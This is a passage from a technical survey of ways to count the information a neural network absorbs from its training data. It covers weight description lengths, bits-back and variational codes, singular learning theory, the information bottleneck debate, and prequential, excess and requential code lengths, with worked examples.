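For a large network, the count can become meaningless because it counts digits of the weights that don't affect any prediction as much as digits that do. Changing one training example usually changes at least the last digits of some weights. If no two training sets lead to exactly the same weights, the weights identify the training set, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the entire data set, no matter how little the network learned.

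With continuous weights, the mutual information is generally infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for any continuous quantity and a continuous function of it. Computers round real numbers, which makes the result finite, but it then reflects the number format rather than what a model has learned. *GILBO* (2018) gives the example of a real number between −1 and 1, whose sign carries 1 bit about it and whose value in the common 32-bit format carries 26 bits.

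Mutual information is also an average over all the training sets that might have been drawn, but usually only one is available. Computing it would require knowing the distribution of possible training sets and retraining on many of them, which is impractical for large networks. It is mainly used to bound the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which a later section covers.

### Weights at limited precision

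The simplest fix is to write the weights with fewer digits and count the bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Only the sender has the labels. Sending the labels directly takes 166,000 bits. The sender can instead transmit a trained network and then correct its mistakes. The table shows how many bits the weights alone would take.

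| How the sender transmits the weights | Bits for the weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per weight | 428 million | 92.9% |
| After standard network compression | 14 million | 93.3% |
| As coordinates in a random low-dimensional subspace | 92,800 | 70% |

In the last row, training could move the weights only within a small, randomly chosen subspace, which the receiver can regenerate from a short seed. Each figure is an upper bound on the description length of a network that performs this well, because a shorter code might exist. Qiu and colleagues' requential coding, covered in a later section, is a method for finding shorter codes by specifying which of its own samples a student model trains on.

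Storing every weight with the same number of digits uses more digits than necessary. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) compares a weight that can change without affecting the loss with one whose last digit matters. The first could be replaced by any constant, so it holds no information about the data, while the second should be stored at full precision.

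### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) proposed a code that sets the precision of each weight separately. Training produces a probability distribution Q for each weight instead of a single value, and a wide Q means that the weight's exact value hardly matters. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on another distribution, P, for coding the weights. The expected code length of a weight is then the KL divergence KL(Q‖P).

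The bits-back argument shows why sending a random value takes fewer bits than sending a fixed one. Suppose P and Q are bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 for P and 0.1 for Q.

1. The sender trains the network and obtains Q.
2. The sender uses a string of random bits, which can be an unrelated message, to pick an exact value from Q.
3. The sender transmits this value using the code based on P. With 20 binary digits after the point, it takes 21.33 bits on average.
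4. The sender transmits the labels, encoded with the predictions of the network that has these exact weights.
5. The receiver decodes the weights and then the labels. The receiver now has the whole training set, so running the same training procedure gives Q.
6. From Q and the exact value, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 2. There are 18.73 of them on average.

The receiver has gained 18.73 bits of other information, so the weight itself accounts for only 2.61 bits of the message. With 40 binary digits, the message would be 41.33 bits long and the other information would be 38.73 bits, so the difference would be the same. If Q were as wide as P, the weight would account for no bits.

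The whole message is called the variational code, and its length is the KL divergence plus the expected loss on the training data. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to a 1990 paper by Wallace. They show that the message is shortest when Q is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating P on the data. That posterior is too complex to compute for a neural network, so Q is chosen from a simpler family, and the code length is an upper bound on the ideal length. The KL term is a true message length only if the message includes the labels, since the receiver needs them to recover the random bits.

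Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules with a network of 521 weights and only 105 training cases. They measured squared error on new molecules relative to always guessing the average, which scores 1. The network scored 0.967 with no limit on its weights, 0.317 with an ordinary penalty on large weights, and 0.286 with noisy weights. But the shortest message came from a network that ignored its inputs and always output the average, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for either the MDL principle or their way of describing weights. They avoided this solution only by counting the weights' description length at 5% of its full value at first and gradually raising that percentage.

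Later evidence suggests that the high bit counts come from the way the weights are described. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 89,000 bits for the weights and labels together, about half the number needed to send the labels uncompressed. A prequential code, which transmits no weights and is explained in the next section, took 45,300 bits. The variational code therefore overestimated the length of the shortest description by at least 43,700 bits.

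Blier and Ollivier also trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. Networks trained in the ordinary way can memorise such labels, but under the variational code the weights ended up with no information and the labels were not compressed at all. With the true labels, the weights accounted for about half of a much shorter message. Memorising a random label reduces the loss by only one bit for each bit added to the weights, so training gains nothing from it when the loss includes the information in the weights. Kolmogorov's structure function also falls by one bit for each bit added to the model once the model has captured all the structure. The result does not apply to a network that has memorised the labels through ordinary training, since its weights do contain them.

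### The choice of code and the curvature of the loss

The KL cost depends on P, which somebody has to choose. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, make this dependence part of their definition. They choose P before seeing the data and then find the Q that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[L_D(w)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where L_D(w) is the total loss on the training set and β is a price: removing one bit from the weights is worth up to β bits of extra loss. The information in the weights at level β is the KL divergence of the best Q. Setting β to 1 gives the variational code, and a higher β gives a coarser description. They compare choosing P to choosing a unit of measurement, and they attach more meaning to the way the number changes with β than to any single value.

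Some choices of P give familiar quantities. In their earlier paper on learning tasks, Achille and colleagues showed that if P gives higher probability to weights that a shorter program can print, and Q is the exact trained weights, the information is the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights. If P is instead the average of Q over all possible training sets, the average information equals I(w;D). Every other P gives a larger average:

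$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right] = I(w;D) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar{Q}\,\|\,P)$$

where Q̄ is the average of Q. The KL cost of noisy weights is therefore an upper bound, on average over training sets, on the mutual information between those noisy weights and the data. Achille and Soatto's *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) gives a bound of this type that standard networks can compute during training.

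If P and Q are both bell curves, the information depends on the curvature of the loss, which describes how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The best Q gives each weight as much noise as the loss can tolerate, with a variance proportional to β divided by the curvature. For a wide P with standard deviation λ, the information in k weights is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2|H| + \tfrac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{\lambda^2}{\beta}$$

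plus a term that does not depend on the curvature. H is the matrix of curvatures (the Hessian) and |H| is its determinant. Four times the curvature in one direction halves the tolerable noise and adds one bit. Because L_D is a sum over training examples, the curvature grows in proportion to their number n, so each weight contributes half of log2 n bits, as the coin's bias did.

The bell-curve version can give far too many bits. Achille and colleagues compared it with the mutual information in the toy model above, which estimates the mean of 100 numbers with one weight. The mutual information was about 4 nats, or 6 bits (a nat is 1.44 bits), while the bell-curve version gave 4,000 to 5,000 nats, even with the most favourable width for P. Training with smaller batches of examples reduced both. In a larger network, curvature was also lower after training on fewer of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.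 Curvature therefore seems more useful for comparing networks than for counting bits.

### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

The curvature formula works poorly when moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the loss at all. Neural networks have many such directions. For example, if the weight on a unit's output is zero, the weights on its inputs have no effect. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models of this kind. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses it to extend the two-part code to neural networks.

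Their code gives a short description to any set of predictions that a large region of weight space produces. If a fraction V of all weight settings produces predictions within a tolerance ε of that set, the description takes log2(1/V) bits. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ now stands for the learning coefficient.

If a model has two weights and its loss rises from the minimum by w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc. The disc's area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises only by w₁², the second weight has no effect and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. Dividing ε by four adds two bits to the description for the disc and one bit for the strip.

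With n training examples, the data justify a tolerance of about 1/n, so the model's part of the code takes about

$$\lambda \log_2 n$$

bits. For a coin, λ is 1/2, which again gives 5 bits for 1,000 tosses. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if every parameter has its own distinct effect, and it can be much smaller if not. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a two-part code exists whose excess over the ideal length grows at this rate. The proof assumes that examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the source exactly, so for a real language model it is a guide rather than a bound.

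For a real network, one can only estimate λ near the trained weights. The method moves the weights randomly around their trained values and measures the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues compared this estimate with a direct test on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions saved during training and sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of bits per weight at that point increased linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

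The agreement is good evidence that both methods track the same property. It doesn't establish how many bits the models hold, because the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. The tolerance was also loose, since a rise of 0.5 nats is about 0.72 bits per token.

### Information in the activations

Many studies of "information in neural networks" measure the information in the activations, the numbers each layer computes from a particular input. If X is the input and T is a layer's activations, I(X;T) is how much the activations reveal about the input. This differs from the information in the weights, which reflect past training data.

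The information a network's weights contain about its training data can be very different from the information its activations contain about an input. In an untrained network whose layers are all invertible, the activations determine the input completely, but the weights contain nothing about any training data. Achille and colleagues find a link when they count only the information about the input that survives adding tolerable noise to the weights. Lower curvature, and so less information in the weights, then also means less information in the activations.

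### The information bottleneck dispute

In 2015, Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed explaining deep learning with the information bottleneck, a principle for summarising data. Under this principle, a good layer T has as much information as possible about the label Y, written I(T;Y), while keeping its information about the input X, written I(X;T), small. For example, it would keep the horse in a photograph and discard the background.

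In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked I(X;T) and I(T;Y) while training small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. They reported a short fitting phase in which both quantities rose, then a long compression phase in which I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) stayed high. They attributed the compression to the randomness of training and argued that it explained why deep networks work well on new data.

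Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the information by sorting the activations into bins and computing the entropy of the binned values. Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the reported compression came from combining this method with tanh as the activation function, the function a unit applies to its total input. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so as the weights grow, more activations fall into the outermost bins and the estimate drops. Saxe and colleagues saw no compression with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. According to *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (Darlow and Storkey, 2019), they also built a network that generalised without compressing, and showed that training can become noisier without any compression following.

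Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains a more basic problem. In a deterministic network with tanh or a similar activation function, I(X;T) is infinite if the inputs are continuous and constant if they are discrete. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, a tanh layer would hold all 12 bits throughout training, so no compression could occur. Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), concludes that the binned estimates reflect geometry, falling when activations for inputs of the same class move closer together than the width of a bin.

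Several replies found compression with other methods. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell adapted the estimator to the activations and found compression even in networks whose activation functions don't level off. The amount varied greatly with the random starting weights. Only compression in the last layer was correlated with better generalisation. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains information irrelevant to the task.

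Darlow and Storkey trained a separate model to reconstruct images from the activations of a larger image classifier, which gives a lower bound on I(X;T). After an early peak, the bound fell by about 97 to 385 bits per image, depending on the layer. But it also fell in a network trained to reproduce its own input, for which no information in the input is irrelevant. They attributed this to the network learning activations that were easier to decode but held somewhat less information. The bound may also fall without any loss of information, if the activations become harder for the reconstruction model to use.

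Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided binning by using networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values. They always found compression in the output layer, but in the hidden layers it depended on the activation function, which partly supports both sides. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that this approach often uses too few samples. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has about 10^19 possible states, but an estimate from N samples can never exceed log2 N bits. With 10,000 images, the limit is 13.3 bits, and an estimate near it reveals little about the layer.

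Nothnagel and Geiger therefore trained 375 networks whose units output only 0 or 1, and mostly measured layers of at most ten units. Most of the networks compressed, with I(X;T) ending at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, I(X;T) fell to slightly above log2 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the layer had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit. However, the more compressed networks were less accurate in 12 of the 19 comparisons. They point out that a layer can lose information by dropping irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task.

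The evidence so far suggests that compression is common but not universal, and that it doesn't explain generalisation by itself. Some recent papers, such as *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), still present the two phases as established, which goes beyond the evidence. The bottleneck is better founded as a training method, where the activations are random by design and I(X;T) is therefore well behaved. In *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise an upper bound on I(X;T) and separately penalise information about the input that the label does not account for. Their method improved classification most clearly when training data were scarce.

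## Information absorbed during training, read from the loss curve

Counting the bits in a network's weights requires choosing which digits matter, and different choices give very different totals. Prequential coding instead counts the bits a model needs to predict each training example just before training on it, so it never has to describe the weights. Any run that logs its loss provides these numbers. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the prequential approach in 1984, and the name is short for "predictive sequential".

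### A sender and a receiver who train the same model

Jiang and Zhou (2025), in *A compression perspective on curriculum learning*, describe the method as a protocol between a sender who has the data and a receiver who wants them:

1. The sender transmits a training script, which fixes the model's design, the update rule and the random seed.
2. Both sides run the script and get the same untrained model.
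3. The sender encodes the first example using the model's probabilities, which takes log2(1/p) bits.
4. The receiver has the same model and so can decode the example.
5. Both sides train on the example in the same way, so their models stay identical.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for each remaining example.

Apart from the script, the length of the whole message is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(x_i)}$$

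where p_{i−1} is the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. This is the prequential code length, and on a graph of loss against examples seen, it is the area under the curve. The script is short and does not grow with the data. A larger model changes only a few digits in it, so billions of weights add almost nothing to the message. If both sides already have the inputs, such as a set of photographs, the sender can use the same protocol to transmit only the labels.

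A simple learner for the coin estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). It uses 1 bit to encode the first toss and updates its estimate after each toss. On the record of 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, it uses 886 bits in total, whatever order the heads came in. The two-part code also took 886 bits, but with this learner the sender never states a bias.

Qiu and colleagues write the average prequential code length as the entropy of the examples plus the KL divergence between source and model, summed over every step of training. Only the KL terms shrink as the model learns. Subtracting an estimate of the entropy therefore leaves an estimate of what the model absorbed, which is what captured information means here.

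### Three baselines for one curve

Suppose a model's expected loss on example i is 2 + 8/√i bits. The loss is 10 bits on the first example, 2.8 on the hundredth and 2.08 on the ten-thousandth, and the total over 10,000 examples is about 21,590 bits. The final model's held-out loss is also about 2.08 bits, so its total loss on 10,000 fresh examples would be about 20,800 bits. With unlimited data, the loss per example would approach 2 bits.

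Blier and Ollivier take the code length needed to send the training data to a receiver without the trained parameters, and subtract the code length needed when the receiver has the final model. They interpret the difference as the information that the parameters contain about the data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this difference the prequential regret.

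Surplus description length subtracts the best achievable loss instead. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* for comparing representations, the numbers a pretrained network computes from an input and passes to a smaller predictor.

Excess description length (EDL) subtracts what the same number of fresh examples would cost under the final model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

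$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where L_test is the final held-out loss. They designed it for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task.

The table applies all three to the example, assuming that the final model's average loss on its own training data is 1.9 bits.

| Baseline | Loss per example (bits) | Amount subtracted (bits) | Gap (bits) |
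|---|---|---|---|
| Final model on the same training data | 1.90 | 19,000 | 2,590 |
| Best achievable loss (surplus description length) | 2.00 | 20,000 | 1,590 |
| Final model on fresh data (EDL) | 2.08 | 20,800 | 790 |

The first gap depends heavily on how closely the model fits its training data. Each 0.01 bit of extra fit adds 100 bits to the gap. A network that memorised the examples perfectly would have a training loss of zero, so the gap would be the full 21,590 bits, including all the noise. The weights would then contain the data, so this figure is not exactly wrong, but it is a poor measure of what the model learned about the source.

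Whitney and colleagues wanted to avoid a different problem. The prequential total keeps growing with the data set and can reverse a comparison. In their example, the label is the parity (odd or even) of a hidden selection of an input's binary digits. If there are 100 digits, an ideal learner given the raw inputs needs 1 bit for each label that tells it something new about the selection, for a total of 100 bits, and nothing afterwards. A learner given only a noisy copy of the label, wrong 10% of the time, predicts well immediately but needs 0.469 bits for every label. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code up to about 213 examples, after which the raw inputs do.

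Their original definition sums the loss in excess of the labels' entropy over an infinite stream of examples. For the raw inputs above, the sum is 100 bits, the length of the hidden rule. For the curve 2 + 8/√i, it is infinite because the excess falls too slowly. The entropy is also usually unknown, so in practice the user picks a loss that counts as good enough and sums only the excess above it. With a threshold of 2.2 bits, the example model reaches that loss after 1,600 examples and has a surplus of about 310 bits. Donoway and colleagues restate the surplus as a finite sum, measured from the best loss that any setting of the weights can reach, and the table uses this version.

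EDL can never exceed that finite surplus, because the final model's loss is never below the best achievable one. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per example tends to zero as the data grow, provided the learner approaches the best loss, but the totals need not converge. In the example they differ by 800 bits at 10,000 examples and by 1,600 at 40,000, and EDL stays at about half the surplus. If the excess loss falls as i^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, EDL tends to a fraction a of the surplus. When the loss falls slowly, the two measures therefore differ greatly, even with very large datasets.

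The choice matters less for the simple coin learner. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the learner's surplus after 1,000 tosses averages about 4.4 bits, which is also the mutual information between the bias and the record. Its EDL averages about 3.7 bits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the area between the loss curve and its final level as the description length of the trained model, so a model is simple if it can be learned from few examples.

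### Blier and Ollivier's experiments

In 2018, Blier and Ollivier ran this protocol on the labels of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Retraining after every example would have been too slow, so they worked in blocks. On CIFAR-10, they encoded the first 10 labels with equal probabilities for all ten classes, trained a network on those 10 examples, and used it to encode the next 10 labels. They then retrained on all 20 and continued this way, doubling the data each time.

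The best network on MNIST encoded all the labels in 4,100 bits, or 0.07 bits per label, and classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed 0.9 bits per label, compared with 3.3 for sending the labels directly, and reached 93.3% test accuracy.

Part of the code length came from the early blocks. A large network trained on a few images overfits them and makes confident mistakes on the next block, so that block's labels take many bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than a uniform code, which gives every label equal probability, after about 1,000 images. Its total code length did not fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced this excess by letting the sender switch to whichever model did best on each block, which took a negligible number of extra bits to specify.

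In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) shortened the codes further by training one network continuously while replaying earlier examples. The table gives their results converted to bits.

| How the sender transmits the labels | MNIST (bits) | CIFAR-10 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Variational code | 22,000–24,000 | 89,000 |
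| Prequential code, 2018 | 4,100 | 45,300 |
| Prequential code with switching, 2018 | 4,050 | 34,600 |
| Prequential code with replay, 2022 | 3,000 | 31,900 |

Bornschein and colleagues cut the total on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, from 4.8 million bits to 2.8 million. The labels in each data set stayed the same, so the improvements came entirely from better learning. Each total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest joint description of the labels and a network.

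The variational code could not compress random labels at all, and no other code is likely to compress them much. Blier and Ollivier proved that the chance of any given code saving more than δ + 1 bits on them is at most 2^(−δ), because there are too few short messages to encode most sets of labels. A sender with 60,000 random digit labels therefore has at most 1 chance in 1,024 of saving more than 11 bits out of 199,000, however large the network. Training on the labels already sent does not help predict the next block, and an overconfident model can make the prequential code longer than the direct one.

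The curve can also show differences that are not apparent in the final loss. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, a network that saw only the red channel did not clearly perform better on held-out data than networks that also saw the distracting channels. However, its prequential code was about 430 bits shorter. Most of this difference arose in the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were learning to ignore the distractions.

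### When EDL is non-negative

EDL is non-negative on average if the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source and no training step raises the expected held-out loss. Donoway and colleagues call an algorithm that meets the second condition population-monotonic. Their proof uses the fact that each example is new to the model that encodes it. The expected cost of example i is therefore the held-out loss of the model trained on the first i − 1 examples, so

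$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta_{i-1}) - L(\theta^*)\right]$$

where L is the held-out loss, θ_{i−1} the weights before example i, and θ* the final weights. If held-out loss never rises on average, no term is negative.

Gradient descent with small steps meets the condition on sufficiently smooth problems. The condition can fail if the steps are too large, or if training continues until the model memorises its training data and does worse on new examples. The condition is stronger than necessary, since the formula only requires the final loss to be no higher than the average loss during training.

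A single run can have a negative EDL even if the learner behaves well. In the earlier lucky run from a coin with a true bias of 0.68, the prequential code length is 886 bits, but the final model would need about 906 bits to encode 1,000 fresh tosses, so the EDL is −20 bits. Donoway and colleagues estimate that the variance of EDL grows in proportion to n, so its typical error grows as √n. In the worked curve, which has an EDL of 790 bits, a scatter of about 2 bits in individual losses would give a scatter of about 200 bits in the total. Subtracting the final model's code length for the same data instead of fresh data avoids most of this noise, since a lucky run lowers both terms. For the coin record, this difference is 4.8 bits whatever the true bias.

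EDL also differs from the improvement in loss. In the worked curve, held-out loss falls from 10 bits to 2.08, but EDL is only 0.079 bits per example, because it compares the final model's loss with the average loss during training. The gap can be large, as in Donoway and colleagues' example of a task made up of many separate concepts. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated facts, each training example tests one at random, and the loss on each fact is 10 bits the first time and zero afterwards. After 100 examples, the model has learned about 95 facts and accumulated about 950 bits of loss, but its EDL is only about 47 bits, because most new questions are still about facts it hasn't seen. After 10,000 examples, it has seen nearly every fact and its EDL is close to the full 10,000 bits. With little data, EDL can therefore be far below the amount of useful information the model has stored.

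### Dependence on the learner and the order of the data

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the data. Donoway and colleagues compare two learners that differ only in step size. Given enough training, both reach the same final loss, but the one with smaller steps accumulates more loss along the way and so has the higher EDL. In the worked curve, 1 extra bit of loss on each of the first 1,000 examples would raise the EDL from 790 to 1,790 bits without improving the final model. They call this dependence a feature because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. But it also means that a higher EDL can come from less efficient learning, so EDL values are comparable only under a fixed training method.

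On CIFAR-10, Bornschein and colleagues lowered one network's prequential code length from 46,700 to 33,600 bits by calibrating its confidence, softening the training labels and rescaling some of its weights.

Repeated passes over the data also change EDL. The receiver already has the examples after the first pass, so further training doesn't lengthen the message, but it can lower the held-out loss. If extra passes reduced the loss in the worked curve from 2.08 to 2.05, the EDL would rise from 790 to 1,090 bits.

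For independent examples in random order, reshuffling does not change the expected code length, though it does change the total for a particular run. A sender who chooses the order can get a shorter code. Jiang and Zhou note that sending documents with widely shared information first can shorten the code for later ones, and for small networks they found orders that gave clearly shorter codes than random shuffling. Trying every order is impossible for a real data set, so nobody knows how far the best order would lower the total. The protocol also limits each model to learning from the examples sent so far, which Flood and Lio (2024), in *Prechastic Coding*, consider a possible handicap. Their alternative uses a guided, noisy sequence of learning steps and can compete with prequential coding in some cases.

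### Random labels, rare groups and answer formats

No model can predict fresh random labels better than chance. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL is zero for such labels, and they report that it fell to near zero when they shuffled the labels of real tasks. Their proof assumes a model that keeps giving equal probabilities to all the labels. A network that memorises the training labels and becomes overconfident on new inputs would have a negative EDL. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, the gap measured on the same data would be at least about 166,000 bits after perfect memorisation, though luck could lower that by a few bits. The two measures differ because the network has stored the labels but learned nothing about the source.

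A rule that applies to a small group of inputs has little effect on average loss. Learning a rule that saves 1 bit on each input it covers lowers held-out loss by 1 bit per example if it covers every input, but by only 0.01 bits if it covers 1% of them. Donoway and colleagues conclude that rare structure also contributes little to EDL, but this seems wrong for total EDL. If the model needs 30 relevant examples to learn the rule, and each takes 1 extra bit to encode, the rule adds about 30 bits to EDL whether it covers every input or 1% of them, as long as the training set contains enough relevant examples. A large EDL therefore doesn't show that what the model learned applies widely. If all the training examples come from the rare group while the test set covers every input, the two terms of EDL are measured on different distributions, and the non-negativity theorem no longer applies.

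The format of answers can also add to EDL. If a model has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", it learns the fixed phrase within a few examples. If the loss on the phrase is 20 bits at first and zero after ten examples, the phrase adds at most 200 bits to the EDL, which is up to 2 bits per example in a set of 100 but only 0.02 in a set of 10,000. EDL per example can therefore fall while the model learns the format and rise later as it learns the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

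### How many bits one label can carry

The mutual information between a yes/no label and the correct hypothesis is at most 1 bit, because mutual information is symmetric and can't exceed the entropy of either quantity. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write that it can be as large as the entropy of the hypotheses, even if the label's own entropy is small. They argue that a single label can give a learner many bits because it can rule out all but one of many hypotheses.

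An individual label can still be very surprising. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and exactly one of them predicts "yes" for some input. If the label is "yes", it carries 10 bits of information and leaves a single hypothesis. This happens only once in 1,024 times, though. Otherwise, the label is "no", which carries 0.0014 bits and rules out just one hypothesis. The average is about 0.01 bits. The most informative input would be one for which half of the hypotheses predict "yes", and even then the learner would need ten labels to find the right one.

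The formal proposition avoids the contradiction only in a special case. It assumes that exactly one hypothesis predicts the observed label and that every possible label is predicted by the same number of hypotheses. Both can hold only if there are as many labels as hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, the label must have 1,024 possible values, and its 10 bits are its own entropy. The proof in the appendix gives the label's contribution to EDL as the logarithm of the number of labels.

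A label worth 1 bit can save many bits later. Suppose a model gives equal probability to two ways of answering that differ on every question. If its weights stay fixed, its loss is 1 bit per question, or 10,000 bits on 10,000 questions, though one label could have identified the right way. In the coin example, using 5 bits to describe the bias saved 119 bits on the record. This helps explain how a few fine-tuning examples can greatly improve a model. It also matters for deciding whether the training taught an ability or brought out one the model already had.

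### Why the gap is not a code for the model

The prequential message of 21,590 bits is a valid code for the trained model because a receiver can rebuild the model from it, but it is very long because it also contains every training example. Donoway and colleagues call EDL a valid description length, but no one could rebuild the model from a 790-bit message. Unlike a two-part code, a prequential code has no separate part for the model. Every bit belongs to some example, so removing the bits that "belong to the data" would leave the receiver with nothing to train on.

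Finzi and colleagues justify the subtraction by the symmetry of information, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. It states that the shortest description of two objects together is as long as the shortest description of one plus the shortest description of the other given the first, up to a logarithmic term. If the prequential message were the shortest description of the model and data together, and the final model gave the shortest description of the data given the model, the difference in length would be the model's complexity. In practice, both lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest descriptions, so their difference can be too high or too low. Finzi and colleagues found that the prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the length from requential coding, which does produce a message that rebuilds a model.

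Yang and colleagues try to make the connection rigorous by proving that the expected gap on the same data is at least the mutual information between the labels and the trained weights, given the inputs. The theorem assumes that the trained model gives the training labels at least as much probability as someone would who knew only the inputs, the weights and the training procedure. The researchers expect this assumption to hold for networks that nearly fit their training data and to fail for those that underfit or memorise strongly. Of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, three severely underfit ones had negative gaps, which cannot be code lengths.

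For any given weights, both sides of the comparison are probability distributions over the possible label sequences, so each adds up to 1. The model's probabilities can therefore be at least as high for every sequence only if the two distributions are identical. Even the coin model doesn't meet this condition. Someone who knows that its one weight is 0.7 knows that the record contains exactly 700 heads and needs 876 more bits to specify the record, while the model needs 881. The gap of about 5 bits is about half the mutual information between the weight and the record, which is 9.97 bits if every bias was equally likely beforehand.

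## Writing a trained model as a short code

Codes for the weights get longer as the network grows, and prequential codes get longer as the data become more random, so either code can be long even when the model has learned little. Subtracting the data's share from a prequential code does not leave a message that a receiver could use to rebuild the model.

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed requential coding, which produces such a message. The receiver does not need the original training data to obtain the trained model, because other data can train it equally well. The sender can choose these from data that the receiver can generate.

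### Sending any sample from a distribution

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a model of a coin that puts the chance of heads at 0.6. The sender also has a better model, which puts it at 0.7, and wants the receiver to have 1,000 tosses from that model. Under the prequential protocol, the sender tosses the 0.7 coin and encodes the resulting record with the 0.6 model. This takes about 912 bits, of which 881 are the entropy of the record and 31 are the KL divergence between the two models. If any record from the 0.7 coin would do, the receiver doesn't need the details that the 881 bits encode.

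Relative entropy coding, also called channel simulation, avoids most of that overhead. The sender and receiver run the same pseudorandom number generator from the same seed and use the 0.6 model to produce the same endless, numbered list of candidate records. The sender picks a candidate that could have come from the 0.7 coin and transmits only its number. In *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*, Flamich and Gündüz (2026) compare this to sending a secret message by cutting holes in a card that reveals the message when the recipient lays it over a page of a book both people own.

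The number has to be about 31 bits long. Roughly 2^881 records are typical of the 0.7 coin, and the 0.6 model produces each of them with a probability of about 2^−912, so about one candidate in 2^31 is typical of the 0.7 coin. In general, the number's length in bits is close to KL(Q‖P), where Q is the distribution the sender wants a sample from and P is the distribution both sides can draw from.

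The sender's rule for choosing a candidate must give the chosen candidate exactly the same distribution as a fresh sample from Q. Taking the first candidate with 700 heads would fail, because the number of heads varies between real records from the 0.7 coin. The simplest rule that works, rejection sampling, goes down the list and accepts candidate x with probability Q(x)/P(x), divided by the largest value this ratio can take. For the coin, the largest value is 2^222, reached by a record of 1,000 heads, which neither coin will ever produce in practice. The sender would therefore accept only about one candidate in 2^222, and sending the accepted candidate's position in the list would take about 222 bits.

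*Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) gave a better rule. Each candidate gets a random arrival time, which increases down the list. The sender divides each arrival time by the candidate's ratio R = Q(x)/P(x) and picks the candidate with the smallest result, so a late candidate wins only if its ratio is large enough. The winner is still an exact sample from Q. Qiu and colleagues show that a winner with R of at least 1 has an average position in the list between R and R + 1. The average of log2 R over samples from Q is, by definition, the KL divergence.

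The receiver also has to know where the number ends, which takes a few more bits. With a standard code for whole numbers, the expected total is at most

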